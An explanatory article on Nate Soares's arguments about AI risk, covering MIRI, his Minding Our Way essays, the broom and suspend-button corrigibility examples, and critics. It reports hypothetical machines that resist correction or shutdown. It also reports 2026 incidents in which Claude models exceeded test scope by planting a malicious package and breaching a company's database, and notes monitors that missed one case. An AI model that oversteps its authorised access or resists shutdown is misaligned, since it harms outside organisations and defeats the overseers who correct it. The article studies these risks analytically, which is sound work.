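# Nate Soares on AI risk: Minding Our Way and his essays for MIRI

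## Who is Nate Soares, and where did he write about AI?

Nate Soares is an American researcher and author who argues that artificial intelligence may threaten human survival. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. A former software engineer at Google, he joined MIRI in 2014 and led it from 2015 to 2023. With Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, he wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods would very probably kill everyone. He also has a personal blog, Minding Our Way, whose best-known essays are about motivation.

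### Career

Soares earned a degree in computer science and economics from George Washington University in 2011 and later worked at Microsoft and Google. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) told MIRI's supporters that he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still at Google, and received a job offer soon afterwards. By the end of May 2015 he had been a research fellow for a little over a year and had written a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Six of the papers went into MIRI's technical agenda, a set of open research problems that the institute compiled for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised the conference, which led to an open letter on AI research. The research priorities document attached to that letter cites MIRI's agenda extensively.

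MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Soares as the primary author of most of the agenda, including the paper "Corrigibility", which is about how to build an AI that does not resist being corrected or switched off. Soares and Yudkowsky say this paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem".

In May 2015, Muehlhauser announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that he was leaving MIRI for a research post at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and that the board had unanimously chosen Soares to succeed him as executive director. The *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) gives 1 June as the starting date. Soares expected to spend much more time on "global coordination" and academic contacts in the new job, and much less on specific mathematical problems.

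He held the post for eight years. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, until then chief operating officer, had become chief executive and that Soares had moved to the new role of president. The two had tried the arrangement from February and made it official in June. Soares wrote that the change largely formalized how things already worked, since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for years. He also wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths until wider public awareness of AI opened new political possibilities. MIRI was then turning from research towards warning policymakers and the public. Soares stayed on the board and kept a central role in setting strategy.

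### Three basic terms

Smarter-than-human AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. A program that can only play chess falls far short of this, even if it beats every grandmaster. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares explained that by "intelligence" he meant the quality that separates humans from mice and took us from the savanna to nuclear weapons, rather than the quality that separates nerds from jocks.

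Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Jon Bateman, the interviewer, suggested that an aligned AI would be "kind of subservient" to human goals, and Soares objected. He wanted to build an AI that is trying to do good things in the first place, not one that wants bad things and has to be forced to behave. He allowed that an AI built to defer to human will might also count as aligned. Either way, he said, the question is how to point the intelligence at a target.

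A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) has a plain account of how such an agent would work. The agent identifies the actions open to it, uses a model of the world to estimate what each would lead to, scores the actions by those consequences, and picks one with a high or the highest score. Where the consequences are uncertain, the usual score is an average weighted by probability:

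EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number the utility function assigns to that outcome. For example, a factory program might have a utility function that counts only paperclips. One plan yields 100 paperclips for certain and scores 100. Another has a one-in-four chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields none, so it scores 250, and the program chooses it. The second plan would still score 250 if it also wrecked the factory's water supply, because the function doesn't count water.

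Soares and his colleagues at MIRI based much of their thinking on agents of this kind. People already disagreed about whether real AI systems would resemble them. GiveWell thought it plausible that someone would eventually build such agents, but also that more tool-like kinds of advanced AI might arrive first and change the situation considerably.

### MIRI in 2015

Soares took over a very small institute that had been founded fifteen years earlier, in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute shifted in 2013 from public outreach to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", an older name for alignment. Its stated mission in 2015 was to solve technical problems in making smarter-than-human AI software robust and beneficial.

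In August 2015 GiveWell put MIRI's yearly budget at about $1 million. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the other established group in the field, had about the same. Elon Musk had recently given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute as research grants, roughly five times the two budgets combined.

On 11 June 2015, ten days into the job, Soares spent three hours answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he reported that MIRI's research team had three people, with a fourth, Jessica Taylor, due in August. When asked what would be left if MIRI vanished, he named Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and Stuart Armstrong as two others who worked on the technical problems themselves.

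Soares acknowledged that the number of people working in the field depended on how it was defined. If it included keeping an AI in a sealed environment or making machine-learning algorithms easier to inspect, many people would be working in it once the new grants went out. But he knew of nobody outside MIRI working on a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. Soares headed MIRI, which depended on donations and had an interest in looking indispensable. GiveWell had no such interest, and it also found only a few relatively small institutes and a couple of new organisations.

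MIRI's small team worked on what it called agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should model the world, make decisions and trust its own reasoning. In its guide to its 2015 essays, MIRI describes asking which parts of the problem would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. Soares's favourite example was the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued that goal. He thought this showed that the theory was missing something that faster computers could not provide.

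Soares named some of the missing pieces. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined an optimal general intelligence in an equation called AIXI, but only under simplifying assumptions that fail in the real world. The standard mathematical ideal of a learner is larger than its environment, whereas any real machine is a small part of its environment and has to reason about things larger than itself. MIRI called part of this gap logical uncertainty. To choose an action, an agent must also judge what would happen if it took each of the alternatives, including those it will reject, and Soares held that there was no satisfactory theory of how to do this. Closing these gaps was the advance he most hoped for within five years, though he called that timetable wildly optimistic and said he would be thrilled with concrete progress on any one of them.

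Critics asked how anyone could make progress without a real system to test. Soares replied that researchers can test ideas mathematically. For example, Armstrong had proposed a formal definition of a "utility-indifferent" agent, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI then found that such an agent can give in to blackmail. Soares considered a proof that an idea fails to be about as concrete as feedback gets. But such a proof applies only to the model, which may not resemble the machines that people eventually build.

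### Minding Our Way

Soares began writing his personal blog before he took charge of MIRI, and in the autumn of 2014 he was posting about once a week. In June 2015 he told the forum that the blog was about personal growth and "mindhacking", by which he meant deliberately changing one's own habits of thought.

The best-known part is *Replacing Guilt*, which he wrote over nearly a year in 2015 and 2016. In the 2022 edition on the Alignment Forum, where he posts under the username So8res, Soares says he aims to help people "remove guilt-based motivation entirely" and replace it with intrinsic motivation. He wanted readers to waste fewer evenings on television and to stop feeling worthless if they quit working before they were exhausted. The series has forty posts in six groups, plus six related posts. It starts from the claim that people may care about things larger than themselves, moves on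 to dropping the word "should" as a source of duty, and later covers how to look at a world in bad condition without despairing.

Other sites have republished the essays, sometimes under later dates. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research closely tied to the discussion site LessWrong, dates the *Replacing Guilt* series to March 2022, about six years after Soares wrote it. The Effective Altruism Forum also has a copy. *Altruistic motivations* (Soares, 2015) first appeared on the blog on 2 August 2015, but the forum copy, *Altruistic Motivations* (Soares, 2019), is dated 4 January 2019. According to a note on that copy, a forum administrator, Aaron Gertler, posted it under Soares's name because Soares had given blanket permission to cross-post his old essays. *Replacing Guilt* (Truda and Soares, 2020) is the official audio version of the series, in 44 episodes. The blog was still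 online in August 2025, when a reader saved a copy of *On caring* that shows a banner for Soares's book across the top.

### Where the AI argument is

*Replacing Guilt* is on the Alignment Forum, but titles such as "Rest in motion", "Self compassion" and "Detach the grim-o-meter" suggest subjects other than AI. One post, "The Stamp Collector", features a robot, which Soares uses to make a point about what people can care about. The eight posts he published in late 2014 include a short story, a piece for a winter solstice gathering, and posts that open on subjects such as sleep, productivity and staying motivated in hard times. Together with the forty posts of the series, its companions and *Altruistic motivations*, these make about fifty posts, none with a title that indicates an argument for AI risk. They are not the whole blog, so there may be a direct argument in another post.

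Two of the essays come close to the subject. In *On caring*, which is about problems too large for anyone to feel their full scale, Soares recommends MIRI as a place to start, along with GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income. He gives no reason for preferring MIRI to the others. *The value of a life* is a parable about a village that pays tribute to a dragon. Near the end, Soares writes that the weapons needed against such dragons will be powerful and "may prove difficult to aim". He does not mention AI there, but it is reasonable to read the line as an allusion to it, given his job at the time and his later habit of describing alignment as a problem of aiming.

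Soares's argument about AI risk is in what he wrote for MIRI. In the summer of 2015 the institute published a series of blog essays on its past work, plans and methods. Soares's "Four Background Claims" is the central one for his argument, and leads up to the claim that smarter-than-human AI would not be beneficial by default. Another essay in the series gives reasons for starting work early. He defended the same position in looser language when answering sceptical questioners on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in a 2017 talk at Google he illustrated it with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. His personal blog is mostly about why a person should work on an enormous problem at all, and how to do so without breaking down.

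In order of date, the main texts are:

- 2014 to 2016, on Minding Our Way: *On caring*, *The value of a life*, *Altruistic motivations* and the *Replacing Guilt* series, including "The Stamp Collector"
- June 2015, on the Effective Altruism Forum: the question-and-answer session
- Summer 2015, on MIRI's blog: "Four Background Claims" and its companion essays
- 2017: the talk at Google
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Yudkowsky

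Two essays by other writers address when to act on a danger: Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (October 2017) and Jacob Falkovich's "Seeing the Smoke" (February 2020), which is not a post on Minding Our Way.

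## Why did Soares think smarter-than-human AI would be dangerous by default?

Soares set out his case in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* in July 2015. He claimed that general intelligence exists, that machines could have far more of it than humans do, that such machines would shape the future, and that they would not be beneficial by default. For each claim, he stated at least one opposing view and answered it.

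### The four claims

The first claim is that humans have a general ability to solve problems and reach goals across many domains. Soares had no formal definition of this ability, and remarked that having one would make it easier to program. He found it implausible that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, a view he credited in some versions to Robin Hanson, because people readily master subjects that were foreign to their ancestors. On the modular view, computers would keep improving at chess or driving without ever becoming generally capable. Soares also argued that because the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, there may be a "relatively short list of key insights" that would let engineers build a general intelligence.

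The second claim is that machines could become much more intelligent than people. Researchers at MIRI tended not to have strong beliefs about the date, but they expected human-level machines eventually, probably within a century. Soares answered three objections:

- Some people think that brains do something no computer can copy. He replied that brains are physical systems, and that a computer can in principle reproduce how any physical system turns inputs into outputs. Even if consciousness were an exception, it would matter only if a machine needed it to solve problems.
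- Others think the algorithms are too complicated for humans to work out for many centuries. Soares pointed out that the genus *Homo* is only 2.8 million years old, which is very little time for natural selection to invent anything complicated.
- A third group thinks humans are already close to the physical limit of intelligence. To Soares that was as unlikely as birds being the fastest possible flyers. Physics seems to allow a simulated brain that runs thousands of times faster than a real one. He also doubted that the wait for physical experiments would cancel out the advantage of such speed.

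Events have supported Soares's first claim and made the second easier to believe. A single language model can now write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems. When Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026, he showed news articles about language models winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

The third claim is that the decisions of such machines would shape the future. Soares agreed that even a brilliant machine would at first have to trade and work with people in a competitive world economy. But he disagreed that this would last, because a selfish actor trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. A machine built to collect stamps, like the one in his blog post "The Stamp Collector", would probably begin by earning money to buy them. With a large enough technological lead, it might use nanomachines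 to turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into stamps.

Soares called that an extreme example. He supported the general point by arguing that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, that humans coordinate slowly, and that software might copy itself, acquire hardware and manipulate people. He said he was less certain of this claim than of his other three, though he still expected the answer to be a clear "yes".

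The fourth claim is that highly intelligent AI will not be beneficial by default. Optimists reply that people have grown more peaceful and tolerant as they have grown smarter, so a smarter AI will work out our values and act on them. Soares agreed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what people want, but he saw no reason why it would therefore do it.

### How an agent would judge a new goal

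The argument for the fourth claim depends on how a machine would decide whether to change its own goals. Suppose engineers build a machine that can edit its own code and whose utility function counts only a cure for cancer. The machine learns, in great detail, that its makers care about patients' consent.

The machine could now add consent to its goals. To decide, it predicts the chance of a cure with and without the edit. With the edit, it would have to wait for volunteers, so it might expect a 90% chance, compared with 95% without it. Because it judges the two futures only by the chance of a cure, it leaves its goals alone. In Soares's version, the shortest path to a cure may involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting any attempt to alter the machine, since alterations would slow the work. The machine may know that its makers would be horrified, and it would use that knowledge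 to predict when they will interfere.

The reasoning works for a machine of this design, but it shows only that the machine would keep whatever goal it started with, good or bad. To conclude that AI would be harmful by default, Soares also had to show that the first goal would probably be wrong. He argued that computers "do exactly what you programmed them to do" and that it is difficult to program what people really intend.

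### The broom and the cauldron

His 2017 talk at Google gave a simpler illustration. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides with the same example, wrote the broom's utility function like this:

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

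With only these two values, the broom's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full. In the slides, Mickey's own utility function also includes −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more".

The table compares the two for three plans, counting only the full cauldron and the flood. The first two probabilities of a full cauldron come from the slides, and the other probabilities are made up for illustration.

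| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Chance of a flood | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 99.9% | 0% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fetch another bucket | 99.99% | 5% | 0.9999 | 0.4999 |
| Make more brooms and keep pouring | 99.999% | 50% | 0.99999 | −4.00001 |

Mickey would stop at once, but the broom prefers the last plan. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Adding another bucket therefore always brings some gain. The gain is only 0.0009 between the first two rows, but the broom's utility function has no penalty for extra water.

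Penalizing the broom for effort may not solve the problem. A penalty of 0.001 for each trip would make it stop now, since another trip gains less than that, but it might then find a method that the penalty doesn't cover, such as getting someone else to carry the water. Soares wanted goals with limits on space, time and effort, and regarded defining them as an open research problem. He also warned that giving the whole system a limited goal may not help if some part of it pursues an unlimited one, such as using as little memory as possible.

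Mickey might also try to switch the broom off. A broom that stops early scores badly, so it has a reason to prevent this. Soares's slides add a suspend button to the function:

U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full and the button is off, 1 if the broom is suspended and the button is on, 0 otherwise

Because lying still is easier than filling a cauldron, the broom might expect a reward of 0.999 from doing the work and 0.9999 from being suspended. It would then do better by getting Mickey to press the suspend button, perhaps by frightening him. If the designers lower the reward for suspension to 0.5, the broom has a reason to stop him from pressing it.

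They could instead adjust the scores so that both outcomes always have the same expected value. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Soares said that the broom would readily approve a software update that deleted the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignored the button. In 2017 he knew of no design that let the operators switch the broom off, made it indifferent to whether they did, and made it protect the button from accidents.

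Most goals create the same incentive. In an example Soares borrowed from Stuart Russell, a robot on its way to buy milk takes the safer road because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed, not because it fears death. Extra resources are also useful for most purposes, so machines with very different goals may all compete with people for them.

Soares also used comparisons from engineering to explain why he expected alignment to be hard. Rockets explode more often than airplanes crash, because greater stress turns small faults into disasters. Engineers can repair a space probe's software from the ground only if the part that receives repairs still works. A powerful search, like a skilled hacker, can find loopholes that would never come up by accident.

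### Two lines of criticism

In 2024 a critic on LessWrong examined each of the four claims. The critic argued that words such as "general" and "smarter" cover many different abilities, and that grouping these under one label makes a vague fear feel like a prediction. The critic also doubted that any AI would have an accurate enough picture of the world for the hardest tasks, such as forecasting the weather in one place three months ahead.

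The critic also complained that there was no detailed scenario. A machine that turned the world into stamps would have to gather enormous resources without anyone stopping it, and every extra step makes the story less likely. The critic could not imagine specialists building the cancer machine without other conditions, and was fairly confident that people would step in if it misbehaved.

The complaint about vague terms is fair, and Soares had admitted he lacked a formal definition. The weather example is a weaker objection, since a machine would only have to plan better than its human opponents, who can't make that forecast either. Extra conditions would help only if the designers left out nothing important, which is the difficulty with Mickey's long list.

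The demand for a scenario is harder to answer. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. But this comparison assumes that the machine already has a champion's advantage over humanity in the physical world. That assumption is the third claim, which Soares was least sure of. The critic's confidence that people could step in also depends on whether that claim is true.

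Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, used language models as evidence against the fourth claim. He argued that people around 2015 had said it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values, but that models trained to follow instructions are weak general AIs and do what their users intend. He did not think this settled the matter, but he wanted people to count it as evidence that the problem might be easier than they had thought.

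The usual reply is that the earlier writers expected AI to understand human wishes and doubted only that it would care about them. Soares's 2015 text supports this. Barnett answered that he knew the distinction and was making a different point, which was that the models both understand instructions and carry them out.

One commenter had a better reply, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom expected AIs to behave well while they were too weak to seize power. Barnett objected that this would count against his own argument only if current models were pretending, and they showed no sign of following a long-term strategy. The commenter answered that Bostrom had also allowed for sincere good behaviour. An AI whose goal was to make its sponsor happy might use ordinary methods until it was clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's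 brain. Another participant feared that serious trouble would begin when AI systems became good at acting on their own. Barnett expected them to improve at this gradually over the next four years, while remaining about as willing to accept correction.

Barnett is right about the examples. Someone who asks a language model how to fill a cauldron doesn't need to mention that a flood would be bad. The model has learned that from human writing, without anyone having to assign the flood a score of −10. But his case against the conclusion is weaker, because both sides expected systems that people can still overrule to behave well.

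### From programmed to grown

Soares's account has changed since 2015. He now describes AI as "grown, not crafted", a phrase he and Yudkowsky use in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers write a training procedure and run it on enormous amounts of data. The procedure gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the network's goals or can simply read them off the numbers.

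The statement that computers do exactly what people program them to do is still true of the arithmetic they perform, but it doesn't help much in predicting how a trained network will behave. The "short list of key insights" is also less convincing now, because although researchers did need new ideas, general ability came more from training at ever larger scale.

Soares had partly allowed for this in 2017, when he told an audience at Google that natural selection had produced general intelligence by a crude search with enough brute force. It had selected humans only for spreading their genes, yet humans came to want love, beauty and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. He expected AI training to go wrong in a similar way. An AI might acquire goals that matched its makers' wishes during training but departed from them once it had more options.

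He also described an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who had a simple evolutionary program design an oscillating circuit. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up an oscillating signal from nearby test equipment.

In this version of the argument, AI could be dangerous even if its designers stated its goal perfectly, because the network might not adopt that goal. In the 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that training will give a superintelligence drives that nobody chose, and that it would kill people as a side effect of pursuing them. At Harvard, Soares asked his audience to imagine mad scientists who had bred highly intelligent "razor crabs" and planned to put them in charge of factories and weapons. The Tech quotes him as saying people should get worried before the crabs start winning Olympiad medals.

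The change also weakens part of the original argument. The cancer machine kept its goal because it scored every future by one fixed standard. A trained network may instead have many tendencies that vary with the situation, and so may have no single goal to defend. It may also learn something like compassion from human writing, without anyone programming it in. Natural selection is also a single, imperfect precedent, because it had no foresight, while developers can test a model and retrain it.

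### How models behaved in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

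In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described this as a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

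This resembles Mickey's broom more than a rebellion. Anthropic said the models had pursued a task recklessly and read the evidence in a biased way. It found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and it had first offered a milder explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic told Congress the cause was the configuration mistake rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position.

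The comparison with the broom has limits. A pure maximiser would carry on after learning that its victims were real. An internal research model stopped at that point, although it usually continued when the researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The models had also been told to attack something in these tests, with the usual safeguards off.

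Newer models did better in a replica of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks extra alignment training may explain part of the improvement, which would support Barnett's view that developers can correct such faults as they go. But the company's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. One set of its automatic monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

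Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A faulty connection can't explain this case, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

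Anthropic nevertheless judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the risk report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They had only that report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

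Their reasoning partly supports Soares, who also expected the danger to come from machines much more capable than these. It means that evaluators have to repeat the judgement as capabilities grow, though it doesn't show that more capable machines would turn on people. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

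## How do the Minding Our Way posts carry the same reasoning?

In April 2015, three months before MIRI published his four claims about AI, Soares posted a story on Minding Our Way about a robot. He told it to make a point about people, but the robot makes decisions the same way as the machine in his fourth claim, which looks for a cancer cure and has no reason to change its goal. Other posts on the blog are also about how a person should live and share reasoning with his case about AI.

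### The robot that collected stamps

*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) describes naive philosophers who find a robot that collects trinkets. The robot always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps, and it ignores dice, bottle caps and twigs unless it expects to trade them for stamps soon. The philosophers call it the stamp collector.

Then they discover that the robot is a program running on a processor in its head. It builds a model of the world from a few sensors. One philosopher reasons that the robot can't be trying to get real stamps, because it has access only to the model and not to its real inventory. The others agree that it must be trying to raise a stamp counter inside its head.

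The narrator has found a way to increase the counter, so he tests this idea by offering the robot either one stamp or ten extra points on the counter. The robot takes the stamp. It also chooses a stamp over an unimaginably large number of points, and over having the counter set to its maximum. The philosophers protect their theory by supposing that the robot gets "stampyness", an inner reward, from refusing such offers. With that addition, no choice the robot made could prove the theory wrong.

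Soares thought the philosophers had made two mistakes. They pictured a little person inside the robot who controls its memory but not the outside world. In fact the counter and the stamps are both physical things that the program can affect, and it has no special access to either. They had also explained one choice by another, since saying that the robot chooses a higher counter leaves the choosing itself unexplained. His own explanation was a procedure:

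1. The robot uses its sensors to build a model of the world, which includes the number of stamps in its inventory.
2. It goes through the actions open to it.
3. For each action, it predicts how many stamps it would then have.
4. It takes the action with the most predicted stamps.

Suppose the robot has 20 stamps when the narrator makes his first offer. It predicts 21 stamps if it takes the stamp and 20 if it takes the points, so it takes the stamp. The points would raise the counter to 30, but the robot doesn't score futures by the counter. Soares agreed that someone could build a robot that did, and that robot would take the points, so the offer is a useful way to tell the two robots apart.

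The philosophers next meet some humans, who at first seem to do only what gives them pleasure. When one human gives money to charity and a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, the philosophers decide that these acts must have been even more pleasurable. Soares argues that people can care about the world outside their heads, and can change it, even though they know it only through their senses.

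The story shows that such caring is possible, but not how common it is. One reader replied that people give more to charity when others are watching, which suggests that they partly want a good reputation. But the robot's test can also be applied to people. If the mother wanted only the comfort of believing that her child was safe, she would stay on the pavement and take a pill that made her wrongly believe it.

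Soares doesn't discuss the dangers of AI in the post, but its robot reasons like the machine in his fourth claim. Both predict the results of their actions, rank them by a fixed standard, and evaluate changes to themselves the same way as any other action. The robot won't raise its own counter because that would bring no stamps, and the cancer machine won't adopt a new goal because that would make a cure less likely. Soares also used a stamp-collecting machine in the July essay, which supports the connection.

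The article "The Stamp Collecting Device" describes an AI of nearly the same design. According to an extract in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.*, the device has an internet connection for one year. It predicts how many stamps would result from every sequence of messages it could send, and sends the one it predicts will produce the most. Soares doesn't mention this article and may not have had it in mind.

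Wanting something in the world, rather than an internal measure of it, is reassuring in people but worrying in a machine. If a robot wanted its stamp counter to be high, engineers could satisfy it by setting the counter to its maximum, though the robot might still resist anyone who tried to lower it. Changing the counter would not satisfy a robot that wanted the stamps themselves.

Another reader complained that Soares had skipped the hard part for AI, designing a program whose goal concerns the real world rather than its own model. Soares had the same difficulty with his diamond example, so he himself didn't know how to build the stamp collector. His story makes the idea of such an agent clear, but gives no reason to expect that engineers will produce one.

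### Caring by multiplication

The robot can easily compare 20 stamps with 20 billion, but Soares argued in *On caring* that human feelings can't do this. He would feel much the same whether someone told him that Sirius was as big as a million Earths or a billion. He thought his "care-o-meter" was set for about 150 people and couldn't register the suffering of billions.

His remedy was to multiply, as Daniel, a student in the essay, does when he thinks about the seabirds caught in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel decides that he would give three minutes of his time, or $3, to clean one bird. Thousands of birds need cleaning, so he multiplies and finds that cleaning them all is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him. At $3 each, that sum would pay for cleaning almost 17,000 birds.

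Daniel then thinks about hunger, war, disease and the future of civilization in the same way. He realizes that he can't spare even the $3, because other problems need it more. Soares believes that famous altruists don't feel more than other people, but have learned not to measure a problem by how strongly they feel about it.

This resembles both the expected-utility calculation and the behaviour of Mickey's broom. But the quality of the result depends on what the calculation includes. Only a full cauldron counts for the broom, whereas Daniel keeps adding things he cares about until the birds are no longer his first concern.

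Soares wrote that quadrillions of future people, or more, might depend on what people do now. Readers who know MIRI will recognise this as a common reason for working to prevent human extinction, but Soares doesn't say in the essay what might cause extinction.

*On 'On Caring'* is a reply from a critic who admired the essay but didn't share many of its intuitions. The critic found it too focused on suffering, since most people are fairly happy and much of the world is improving. Some large problem will always remain, so the critic saw no point in feeling crushed by such problems. The critic also found a child's death from a preventable disease far more tragic than the peaceful death of an 80-year-old, whereas Soares had called every death tragic whatever its cause.

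None of this contradicts the claim that feelings don't scale. Someone who cares most about children can still multiply the loss of one child by the number who die. The evidence on happiness is also thin. The critic searched for about five minutes and found hardly any data for sub-Saharan Africa, where much of the world's worst poverty is.

The critic's indifference to "potential people" matters more for Soares's case. The critic would be equally content with a world of 800 million people or one of 80 billion, provided that their lives were equally good. On that view, the quadrillions of potential people don't count. This weakens the case for preventing an AI disaster but doesn't eliminate it, because Soares expected such a disaster to kill people who were already alive. How much it weakens the case depends on when the disaster would happen, since few people alive in 2015 would still be alive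 a century later.

The critic also wanted room for other goals, such as learning mathematics, writing novels or travelling, and thought it fine to give to charity only now and then. Soares wrote that readers could be good people without sharing his outlook. But the critic's point does limit what the multiplication can prove. Daniel can use it to work out how large a problem is, given what he cares about, but it doesn't show that helping strangers should outrank everything else in his life.

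### The dragon's tax

*The value of a life*, from February 2015, is about what people should do when they can't save everyone. A dragon arrives in a village whose inhabitants don't age. Every year it demands gold from each villager in proportion to their age, and it will eat anyone who can't pay. The villagers dig for gold with their bare hands and lose ten people in the first year. They work even harder in the second and lose fifty. In the third year they spend time hunting, gathering food and making tools, and they lose a hundred, but in the fourth they lose only two.

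The dragon then raises the tax, and over many years the village grows into a civilization. Some of its people write books or make films, because entertainment helps the miners produce more gold. By then, saving one more life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets. Alice, a citizen, concludes that a life is worth a thousand viewings of a film. Bob replies that nobody can put a price on a life.

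Soares thought each of them was half right. The price of a life is what it costs to save one more person while the dragon is there, and the villagers must use that price to save as many people as possible. The value of a life is what they would give up for it if there were no dragon, which would be far more than a thousand film tickets. The gap between price and value measures how bad their situation is.

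Soares tested this with a hypothetical button that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random person. He would press it for $10 and give the money to a charity that saves lives. If the charity saves one life for every $5,000, then $10 saves 0.002 lives on average, while pressing the button kills 0.000001 people on average. The donation therefore does two thousand times as much good as the button does harm. Soares estimates that driving a car for a year is about a hundred times as likely to kill someone as pressing the button.

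Soares also said that humanity might one day tear apart a thousand suns to prevent a single death. One reader objected that the same suns could support trillions of people for billions of years, so there would always be something else to use them for. This is a good objection to the image, but it doesn't undermine the distinction, since even in a very rich world a life would have a price, and that price could still be much higher than a few thousand dollars.

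### Only results count

The last post of *Replacing Guilt*, "How we will be measured", takes the emphasis on results further. Soares, writing as So8res, summed it up by saying that people will be measured "only by what actually happens". Neither hard work nor a good excuse counts in itself. He meant this to relieve guilt, because a person who has learned from a mistake gains nothing by continuing to suffer over it. They only need to consider the actions open to them and take the one most likely to lead to a good future.

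That is the stamp collector's procedure with a different goal. Soares didn't prescribe the goal, and he gave the same advice to people working for their own happiness, for their children or for the distant future. Leaving the goal open is tolerant toward human readers, but in his case about AI it is the source of the danger, because the procedure works just as well for a machine whose goal is to collect stamps.

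Suppose someone presses the button for $10, the one-in-a-million death occurs, and the donation happens to save nobody. This case is difficult for the rule because the choice was terrible judged by its results but right by Soares's own arithmetic. People can choose only by what they expect, so results are a poor test of a single decision, even if they are all that matters in the end.

Applied to AI, the rule would mean that a company's good intentions don't matter if its machine does harm. Soares doesn't draw this conclusion in the post, but it fits his example of Mickey, who wanted only a full cauldron.

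### Weapons that are hard to aim

Some of the dragon's subjects work deep underground, designing the weapons that Soares warned might be hard to aim. The dragon seems to stand mainly for death, since Soares closes with lines by Wilfred Owen about making war on Death. The weapons could stand for medical research, though "hard to aim" would be an odd description of it.

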